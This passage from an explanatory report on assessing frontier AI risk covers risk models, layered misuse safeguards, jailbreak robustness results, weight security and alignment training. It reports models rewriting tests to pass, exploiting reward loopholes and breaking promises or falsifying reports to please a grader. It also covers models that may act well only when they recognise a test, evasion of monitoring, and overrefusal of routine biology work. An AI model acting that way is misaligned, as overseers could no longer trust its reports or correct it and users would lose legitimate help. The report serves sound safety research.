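(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.49

If the model fails the test, the probability that it is able drops to 7%. The same calculation can account for doubts about the test. If sandbagging or poor elicitation means that an able model passes only 60% of the time, the probability after a failed test is 22%. The network then updates every variable that depends on the model's ability.

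To build such a network, researchers break the threshold down into measurable variables, draw the arrows and fill in the tables. They can use benchmarks, attacks by hired testers, incident reports and expert judgment. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a small imaginary dataset, whose size reflects the expert's confidence. For example, an estimate of 30% with a weight of 10 counts as 3 successes in 10 attempts. If 12 of 20 real attempts then succeed, the combined estimate is 15 in 30, or 50%.

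The main output is a probability for each risk level (low, medium, high and intolerable). Users can also assume an intolerable outcome and use the network to find its most likely causes, or vary one input at a time to see which matters most.

The paper's case study on phishing has better evidence for some variables than for others. In one experiment, automated personalised messages got 54% of recipients to click, compared with 12% for traditional phishing, which is directly useful for a variable about targeting. The evidence on volume is harder to use. Recorded phishing attacks rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025, but nearly half of that period came before ChatGPT, and the totals don't show which attacks used AI. Industry reports may also exaggerate the threat to increase demand for security products.

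The tables can become very large. A variable with ten possible causes, each either present or absent, needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, so they can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. Somebody has to keep the network, including its structure, up to date. Even a perfect network would not settle how much risk is too much, which Jackson and colleagues call "a societal, not statistical, challenge".

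SaferAI's approach is better suited to choosing between safeguards, because it shows which step of an attack each safeguard would make harder and how much damage it would prevent. Its nine narrow scenarios cover only part of the total cyber risk from releasing a model. The January proposal comes closer to the question a regulator would ask, but it needs more data and an agreed definition of "intolerable". SaferAI has also published estimates using its approach, while the January paper offers a method but no definitive threshold.

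People from both projects co-wrote the September comparison of the two approaches. This makes its list of weaknesses more credible, but it also means their confidence that such methods can mature is not independent. The workshop participants broadly agreed that the field will need several risk models for different questions.

### Checking the estimates

Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophes can't be checked against past events, as insurers check flood models against records of floods, because no such catastrophe has happened and the estimates are meant to help prevent one. SaferAI did roughly check its ransomware baseline. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much as the baseline's ten groups, ransoms would total about $600 million per year, not far from the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted for 2024. This supports the assumptions about ransoms without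 AI, but it doesn't test the estimate of how much AI adds.

Researchers can also test parts of a risk model. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing its estimate for one step with the result of an uplift trial before adding that result to the model. Researchers could also give the model only the information available before a known attack and check whether it would have predicted the attack. Judging by the espionage campaign, SaferAI's simulated experts would probably have done badly on that test.

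Simulated experts are still attractive when time is short. The workshop participants thought assessors should update a risk model whenever the evidence changes substantially, such as when a company releases a much more capable AI model. At Anthropic's recent pace, that could mean five updates a year, and a human panel may need months to produce one. But simulated experts are built on the same kind of AI they assess, so they may share its blind spots. Jackson and colleagues add that more capable systems might strategically bias their estimates.

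### Why loss of control is harder to estimate

To estimate ransomware risk, analysts can start from the number of known criminal groups and past attacks. For loss of control, they would need to know how often an AI system tries to escape or undermine human oversight, but no base rate exists for this. Behavioural tests provide only an upper bound on this rate. If a model ran a million sessions a year, even the best-case bound of 1 in 770 from an audit the size of Anthropic's would still allow about 1,300 attempts a year.

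Experts also disagree about how loss of control would happen. They broadly agree on the steps of a ransomware attack, but Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK for loss of control. People who expect training to produce hidden goals would draw a different tree from people who expect mostly accidents, so asking both groups to put numbers on the same tree would not resolve the disagreement. Averaging their numbers could also produce an estimate that nobody on the panel believes. If half the panel put a probability at 0.1% and the other half at 10%, the average would be about 5%.

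A misaligned model might also behave well because it recognises a test, so passing the test may be only weak evidence that it is safe. Suppose assessors put the chance that a model is deceptive at 10%, and that a deceptive model would pass their test 95% of the time and an honest one 99% of the time. After a pass, the probability of deception falls only to 9.6%.

Safeguards are harder to include for the same reason. In the power company example, the safeguard removes a fixed share of the added risk. If the threat is the AI system itself, the abilities that make it more dangerous may also help it get around the safeguard, so the share removed could shrink as the danger grows.

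Assessors can still estimate parts of the risk. They can instruct a model to evade its monitoring and count how often it succeeds, and near misses such as the break-in at Hugging Face provide some data. Anthropic describes the overall risk in words, which avoids inventing a number, but readers can't tell whether its change from "very low" to "low" in September meant the risk had risen by 10% or tenfold.

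### False precision

Many workshop participants doubted that the available data justify more complex risk models. A detailed model built on sparse data can seem more accurate than it is, and its results may vary widely depending on poorly supported assumptions.

SaferAI's ransomware baseline shows how uncertain these estimates can be. With the chance of success fixed at 6.4%, yearly damage is $1.7 million if every other input is set to its low value and $2.4 billion if they are all set to their high values. The inputs are unlikely to all be extreme at once, but a rough calculation that treats their errors as independent still gives a 90% range whose top is about 90 times its bottom. In the British nuclear industry, the gap between an unacceptable and a broadly acceptable risk is a factor of 100, so an estimate this uncertain could span nearly the whole gap, even before the effect of AI is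 included.

Murray and colleagues reply that explicit numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. For example, their figure of ten groups starts from 700 affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks using ransomware supplied by others. They assumed that 200 of these were groups of the right size and that 40% of those groups attacked companies of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through a software flaw, which leaves about ten.

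A critic can challenge any of these steps more specifically than a rating of "high risk". For example, other sources that Murray and colleagues cite found data theft in 83–96% of ransomware cases, although they don't show how often the attackers also encrypted the data. If attackers did both in 80% of cases instead of 40%, the estimated damage would double.

In the January paper, Jackson and colleagues add that probability distributions prevent the false precision of single figures. This is true for uncertainty about the inputs, but a distribution can't account for a kind of attack that nobody listed or for errors in the causal diagram, so the true uncertainty is wider than the published range.

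There is therefore a strong case for using explicit numbers to examine the reasoning behind a risk estimate, but a much weaker one for using them to show that total risk falls below a limit. Comparisons are more reliable than totals. In the power company example, the 90% safeguard is better than the 50% safeguard whatever the multiplier is. Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest that agreement between risk models on which measures work best may matter more for decisions than the accuracy of their totals.

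Whether a safeguard is worth its cost still depends on the size of the risk. At $1 billion per successful attack, the 90% safeguard prevents an expected loss of $1.8 million per year if the multiplier is 1.2, and $81 million if it is 10. A company can't tell from that range whether to spend $20 million a year on this safeguard, but it knows it needs to measure the multiplier.

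## Safeguards against misuse

In the power company example, a single safeguard removed 50% or 90% of the risk that AI added. Real developers use several at once, so they need to know how much risk each one removes and whether the others still work when it fails. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists five main practices: filtering the training data, further training to make the model behave safely, monitoring, access control, and testing before release.

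### The layers a request meets

Access controls determine who can send a request. For example, organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply through Anthropic's verification programmes to use Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2. Vetting lets a vaccine researcher get answers that an unvetted user can't, but an impostor who passes the check also meets fewer obstacles than an ordinary user. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* therefore recommends extra oversight wherever a company relaxes a model's restrictions, and a separate report on the safeguards of each version it offers.

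Developers also train the model itself to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones, and some train it to reason about the rules before answering. This needs no extra system, but the model has to detect harm in text that an attacker has written to mislead it.

Filters, such as the classifiers on Fable 5, check the user's request, the model's answer or both. They can also check the model's reasoning or internal activity, which may reveal a harmful answer before the user sees any of it. Anthropic trains its filters on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless conversations.

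AI companies can monitor accounts for suspicious patterns across many conversations and ban users. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The users included state-backed research groups, according to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026). The cases show that monitoring can detect worrying work by real scientists, even though their individual questions may look like ordinary research. But nobody knows how many similar cases Anthropic missed, and monitoring often catches people only after they have received some help.

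### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose that three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. If all three miss the same requests, 10% get through, and the second and third layers add nothing.

Even a small overlap in what the layers miss can greatly increase the share of harmful requests that get through. Suppose 1% of harmful requests get past every layer for a shared reason, such as a gap in the examples used to train all three. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 9.1% of the other requests. If those other failures are independent, the total that gets through is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³, or about 1.1%, which is 11 times the figure for fully independent layers. Adding a fourth layer of the same kind would barely help, because nearly all remaining failures come from the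 shared gap.

Attackers can also try again. At 0.1% per attempt, someone who made about 700 independent attempts would have an even chance of at least one success. Monitoring matters here because it limits the number of attempts. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability b, the chance of success before a ban is

p / (p + (1 − p)b)

With p at 0.1% and b at 5%, the chance of success is about 2%. An attacker who could open 35 accounts would again have about even odds, so bans work much better when the company also checks who its customers are.

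A strong safeguard can hide the failure of a weak one when the two are only tested together. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, found an example while testing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tasks that ask an agent to help get around the safety screening of DNA orders. Every version refused all of these requests with the full production safeguards on, but an early version refused only 2.1% with the biological filters off, although earlier OpenAI models had refused them all.

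SecureBio reported the problem four days after it got access. A week later it received updated versions, and the new model refused every request on these tasks even without the filters. This turnaround is fast enough for the current pace of releases. It was possible because OpenAI let an outsider test each layer separately, which GovAI finds is still uncommon for access controls and monitoring.

### How hard the safeguards are to break

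The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Its experts act as attackers and record how long they take to find one. The answers they extract are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The effort needed to break safeguards has risen for some models. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to break one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse, and over seven hours to break those of another model released six months later. They used a publicly known weakness against the first, but had to develop a new technique for the second. This is a large improvement, though the comparison covers only two models in one of the best-defended fields. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

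In data from a public attack competition, more capable models were hardly any harder to break, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness. The institute attributes strong safeguards mostly to the work companies put into them. Developers therefore can't expect a more capable model to be better protected unless they also improve its safeguards.

The research non-profit FAR.AI compared companies directly by running the same attacks on each one's model. For the study, which Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe, a program assembled 1,000 attack prompts at random from known components, and an experienced tester designed another 500. The researchers tried each prompt on a small sample of harmful requests and kept those that worked at least half the time. The survivors went through a second round and then a full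 set of 360 requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A prompt counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one field. These are the results for the newest models in July 2026:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random prompts | Among 500 expert prompts | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
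| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The costs assume an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools and searches at random. They are useful for comparing models but are not market prices, and the $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that the gap can be closed because other companies already use defences against every kind of attack that worked.

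The zero counts for Gemini and Grok don't rule out successful jailbreaks. By the 3/n rule, no success among 1,000 random prompts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.3%. FAR.AI's components can form over 100 million prompts, so up to 300,000 of them might still work. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can be particularly effective against well-defended models. In a sample checked by people, their automated graders missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes, so the true counts for Gemini and Grok could be higher.

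Newer results come from the security company Gray Swan, which runs public contests to collect attacks and tests models with them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets help with a biological or chemical weapon. For three models that OpenAI and Google released in November 2026, the figures are:

| Model | Biological misuse | Chemical misuse |
|---|---|---|
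| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 6.2% | 5.7% |

In Gray Swan's contest that month, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant of 24 models to 11.4% for the least.

These figures don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is easier to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted everything FAR.AI tried. Gray Swan counts every successful attack, while FAR.AI counts only techniques that work on most requests in a field, so a technique that worked 3% of the time would have scored zero at FAR.AI. The AI Security Institute reports hours of work by experts, who can study one model and adjust their attack until it works. The tests also use different requests, graders and model versions. Each test can rank the models it covers, but nobody can convert hours into dollars or percentages.

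None of the three shows how much harm a jailbreak would allow. A model may comply and still give a wrong answer, or one that a novice can't use. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic is building a common benchmark with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others to measure the impact of jailbreaks. Until such a benchmark exists, a company can show that its safeguards have become harder to break, but not how much risk they remove.

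### What blocking too much costs

A company could block nearly every biological attack by refusing all questions about biology. Anthropic came close to this when it launched Fable 5 with filters that sent almost all biology questions, including those about symptoms and lab results, to a weaker model (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In August, Anthropic rewrote the filters' rules, and the number of biology questions they diverted fell by about 85%.

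Because dangerous requests are rare, a filter can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of dangerous requests but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. It would then block about 1,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one it stops. Cutting false alarms by 85% without missing more dangerous requests would reduce that number to about 150.

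Safeguards against misuse are difficult to design in biology because legitimate research can resemble dangerous work. Developing a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of models and software on 61 routine research tasks and 46 tasks that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones, which made them less useful without making them much safer.

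According to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), the company's Grok 4.6 was the best model on this test, although Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's comparison. Both results can be right because LatchBio disguised its hazards as ordinary research, while FAR.AI attacked the safeguards directly. FAR.AI's expert prompts also produced no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, and the model's weaknesses were in the other four fields.

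Safeguards can also change after a test. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated tests of models on 542 biology questions, some hazardous and some harmless or borderline. Between 29 October and 5 November, the share of acceptable questions that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, while it still refused nearly all the hazardous ones. Grok 4.7's refusals of hazardous questions fell from 88.5% to about 80% within a month. The result for Opus 5.5 suggests that a company can make a model refuse fewer acceptable questions without making it answer more hazardous ones. However, the tests didn't use jailbreaks, so they don't show whether the looser filters are easier to bypass.

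### The precaution of 2025

Anthropic first used this stronger protection in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, before it knew whether the model was dangerous enough to need it. The model had clearly improved on its predecessor in key tests, and Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that it would help people with a basic scientific education develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In July, OpenAI added layered defences to ChatGPT Agent. Under this approach, inconclusive tests were enough reason to add safeguards, whereas previously a company might have waited for evidence of danger.

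A safeguard can be worth buying even when a model is probably safe, because leaving out a needed safeguard can cost far more than buying an unneeded one. For example, suppose a dangerous model would cause an expected loss of $1 billion a year, and a safeguard costing $20 million a year would halve that loss. The safeguard would save $500 million a year if the model is dangerous and nothing if it isn't, so it is worth buying if the chance of danger is above 4%. A test that leaves a 10% chance of danger would therefore justify buying it.

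Waiting for better evidence would also have meant that Anthropic had to hold back the model or release it with weaker safeguards for most of a year, the time a randomised laboratory trial takes. The company also wanted to develop and test the new protections before it needed them. This seems to have worked. By August 2026, its own tests had found that Fable 5 could give a would-be bioweapon maker "significant uplift", and it had already spent over a year improving its filters. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards in their comparison to that kind of long investment.

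Anthropic said it might remove the protections from Opus 4 if further tests showed that the model did not need them. But tests can rarely rule out danger completely, so a temporary precaution can easily become permanent. Much of the burden falls on biologists with harmless questions, and a company that can't measure how much the protections help has trouble deciding when that burden has become too great.

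### Protecting the weights

Filters, monitoring and bans work only while the company runs the model. Someone who steals its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without these safeguards. Under the 2025 rules, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to prevent such theft. For example, two people have to authorise access to the weights, and company computers run only approved software.

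Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which slows theft because a frontier model is a very large file. For example, the open-weight model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the security company F5. At one byte per parameter, a copy would take up 2.8 terabytes. A thief could send that out in about 47 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but would need 32 days at one megabyte per second, which gives the company more time to notice.

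In 2025, Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at skilled non-state attackers, and said it still had to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders. A government's intelligence service has more money, time and ways to recruit staff than these attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which collected the views of security specialists, lists a US strategy to deter other nations from theft or sabotage among the ten most important priorities, and a company cannot provide this itself. If a state stole the weights, later improvements to the company's filters would not affect the stolen copy.

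### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights. This benefits users, who can run the model privately, adapt it and study it, knowing that the developer can't withdraw a version they depend on. But the developer also can't recall a dangerous model or repair its safeguards. Users can switch off the filters and cheaply remove the refusals the model learned in training. Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

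Recent open models did little to prevent misuse. When the AI Security Institute tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber tasks, the model occasionally refused, but this hardly slowed the testers. The Decoder reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 helped develop exploits and carry out offensive cyber operations without refusing.

The remaining option is to build the protection into the weights. Refusal training teaches a model to withhold knowledge it still has, so further training can bring that knowledge back out. Filtering the training data is meant to prevent the model from learning it. For example, a developer would remove papers on making viruses more dangerous before training. Filtering would also be a useful extra layer in a closed model, since a jailbreak can't extract what the model doesn't know.

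The UK AI Security Institute reports early evidence that filtering training data can keep a model from gaining harmful abilities while preserving useful ones, but says it is unclear how precise or effective this can be in practice. A user could still give the model the missing documents or train it on them. Filtering is also harder to apply to cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers need the same skill at finding flaws.

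Tamper-resistant training is meant to stop people from restoring a model's harmful abilities through further training. The evidence that it works is weak, and the institute has seen only limited progress in defending open-weight models, even in exploratory academic work. Developers can't yet rely on it to make a dangerous model safe to publish, and a failure after publication would be permanent.

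### How long safeguards buy protection

If open models eventually match today's closed ones, safeguards on closed models delay misuse but don't prevent it. The delay depends on how far behind the open models are. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

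The institute tested models on 70 short tasks and on attacking simulated company networks from start to finish. On the short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a 32-step network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The second comparison is less certain because the institute has fewer networks than short tasks. The institute also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the real gap may be slightly smaller.

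The gap may be wider after a sudden jump at the frontier. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest increases in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen. If open models lag by four to seven months, they would reach similar ability between August and November. Kimi K3 came out in July and did better than GLM-5.2, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, still found it significantly below the newest closed models. UK AISI warns that its estimate of the lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the April jump.

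Faster progress could shorten the delay. Suppose open models trail closed models by a factor of 2.8 on some measure of ability. Open models would need six months to reach the level of today's closed models if the measure doubles every four months, but only three if it doubles every two. The delay would stay at six months only if open models fell further behind in ability, for example because closed companies kept their best AI researchers, human or automated, to themselves.

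The safeguards still have value if people use the delay. The AI Security Institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", when defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools without restrictions. The buffer is longer for defenders who get access before the public, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. But a hospital that takes eight months to install a security update would still be exposed when an open model caught up after seven.

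## Training models to act as intended

Filters and account bans target a model's users, so they help much less against misalignment. The main protection against misalignment is alignment training, the part of training meant to make a model act as its developers and users intend.

### How the training works

Developers start by writing down how the model should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Under these documents, the model should, for example, be honest, refuse certain requests, and follow the company's rules over a user's instructions when the two conflict.

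To train a model on the document, developers need scores. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one, or another AI model does this with the specification as its guide. Developers then fit a reward model, a program that scores answers so as to reproduce those choices. In the usual version, the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

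where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If judges prefer A three times out of four, its score should be about 1.1 higher. The reward model can then score millions of answers that no person has read.

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses the scores to change the model. The model answers the same prompt several times, and training adjusts its parameters so that answers with above-average scores become more likely. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes a small example with 100 rounds of training. Each round used 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, for a total of 51,200 answers.

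For programming and mathematics, developers often replace the reward model with a program that tests the code or compares the answer with a known one. Companies use a lot of this training, which doesn't depend on human preferences. Bengio and colleagues found that capability gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training.

### Where a wrong goal gets in

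*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) compares a faulty specification to King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold, which lost him his food and his daughter. A specification of conduct is much longer than Midas's wish, but it can't cover every case either. For example, one that requires a model to finish its tasks and keep its promises may not cover what to do when finishing a task means breaking a promise.

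Judges also introduce errors. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that people's judgements mix what they want for its own sake with what they think will help them get it. For example, a rater may prefer answers with citations because citations usually make an answer more reliable. A reward model fitted to those ratings may give high scores to citations even when they don't make the answer more reliable, and would then reward a model for inventing them.

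Automatic checks avoid this problem but measure only part of what the developer wants. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a practice environment whose scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task, so the agent earns a reward for completing it even when a person would have wanted the agent to stop. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports experiments with four games that contained loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that the safety organisation Redwood Research trained on coding tasks, both of which learned to pass the tests by rewriting them.

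Højmark and colleagues cite experiments in which training a model to cheat on tests also made it misbehave in unrelated situations. One remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that it may exploit the test, so that cheating doesn't teach it to disobey instructions. This helps, but the model can still learn unwanted behaviour.

More training of the same kind won't necessarily correct a wrong goal. One model might try to do what its developers intend, while another tries to get a high score. If the grader rewards the intended behaviour on 98 tasks out of 100, both models can earn full reward on those 98. On the other two, only the score-seeking model gets the reward, so training slightly favours the model with the wrong goal.

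### Judging work that is better than the judge's

The grader's error rate will probably rise as models take on harder work. Some hard work is easy to check, such as a completed sudoku, but it is hard to check a research strategy or a claim that a large program has no security flaws.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers contain a serious flaw, and a reviewer notices 80% of the flaws. Then 2% of all answers are flawed but still earn a reward. If a stronger model's answers are flawed as often, but the flaws are subtler and the reviewer notices only 20% of them, that share rises to 8%. Training makes the flaws that reviewers notice rarer but does nothing about the others, so the reviewer could find fewer and fewer flaws in work that had hardly improved.

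Amplified oversight means using AI to help people evaluate AI, and Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on it. The simplest form is critique, in which a model points out possible faults and a person decides whether they are real. OpenAI tested this on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to those of human contractors in 63% of cases. The model caught more bugs than the contractors, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false reports.

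In debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers, a weaker judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that it would be harder to defend a lie than to refute one. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, the opponent can point to that step, and the judge has to check only that one. This fails if the opponent can't find the false step or the judge can't assess it.

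Tests of debate have covered two different gaps between judge and debater. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters had read a story that the judge had not. After a debate, AI judges answered 76% of questions about the story correctly and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate. This is a large improvement, but the judges lacked only information and could have understood the story if they had been allowed to read it.

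*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimates how often oversight would succeed when a model is more capable than its overseer. It measures the gap in Elo points, the chess rating scale on which a player with a 400-point lead should win about 10 games out of 11. At a 400-point gap, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, but only 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors hidden in code and 9.4% for a war game. Success rates were lower at larger gaps. The experiments all used models far weaker than today's, so they are better evidence about how oversight declines as the gap grows than about how well it would work now.

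### Siding with the grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether RL increases reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model is hard to detect because it may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

Simply telling a model what its grader wants doesn't work well as a test, because the model may suspect a trick. Højmark and colleagues instead trained it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers, say, double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

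rate of double quotes (grader prefers double, leadership single) − rate of double quotes (grader prefers single, leadership double)

A positive number means the model sides with the grader. The choice of quotation marks is arbitrary, so a model has no other strong reason to change its style. Højmark and colleagues validated the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

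They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single capabilities-focused RL run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The shift toward the grader was clear in two of the four main tests and uncertain in the other two.

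In another test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool, then needs that tool to finish its task. This time the documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
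|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it learned from the documents, so most of the change came from learning that honesty is rewarded. A model that is honest for that reason may stop being honest when honesty isn't rewarded. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

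The study covers one run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. The released version of o3, which also had safety training, falsified logs far less often, but Højmark and colleagues did not measure whether it was less reward-seeking.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) used the same method to try to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this type of RL, but found no such increase. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model may only mean that the invented documents didn't work well. The Olmo 3 result is therefore weak evidence against the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that RL always has this effect.

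Anthropic's models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. A model can be aware of a grader without obeying it, but Fable 5's awareness evidently affected its behaviour, since suppressing its internal representation of the grader changed what it did and lowered its reward.

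### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The o3 experiment found an increase but did not establish its cause. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., 3 December 2026) offers a mathematical framework for such changes. It separates the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team checked this breakdown in several RL experiments. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model.

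A simple calculation shows how training in more environments can favor reward-seeking over narrow habits. Suppose training has 100 rounds, and each successful use of a strategy multiplies its weight by 1.1. Reward-seeking starts with a thousandth of the weight of each narrow habit, which works in only one environment. With one environment, both strategies grow equally, so reward-seeking still has a thousandth of the habit's weight. With the rounds split evenly among ten environments, each habit succeeds in only ten rounds and grows 2.6-fold. Reward-seeking succeeds in all 100 and grows almost 14,000-fold, ending with about five times the weight of any one habit.

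But trying to do what the developers intend is also a general strategy, and varied training would favour it over narrow habits in the same way. Which of the two strategies training reinforces more depends on how common each is at the start and how often graders reward something the developers didn't want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers it far from certain that reward-seeking or similar motives will arise, partly because inoculation prompting can help well-intentioned models score nearly as high. The o3 results don't settle the question, because the four versions differed in how much training they had received, and the experiment did not separately vary how diverse that training was.

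### Teams of agents

Developers mostly train and test a model on its own, but companies also run many copies together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, one acting as project manager and eight as programmers. The study covered five Claude models, with about 30 runs for most combinations of model and team design.

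In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500, so the average would be at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

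With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams of agents than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and at most about 5 for two less capable models. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, however. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

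Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Each programmer finished its own part, but teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the fault when they did notice. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviours reduced the average advantage of a single agent over a team from 24 points to 4. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

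Several obvious remedies did not work reliably: a group chat, having agents review each other's work, reviews focused on safety, and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible. Putting one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file, worked better. In the sepsis task, this increased the share of cases caught, on average by 26 percentage points. Also having the manager write a safety document before dividing up the work brought the gain to 32 points. The document did not lead agents to test more, so it probably just made each of them more cautious.

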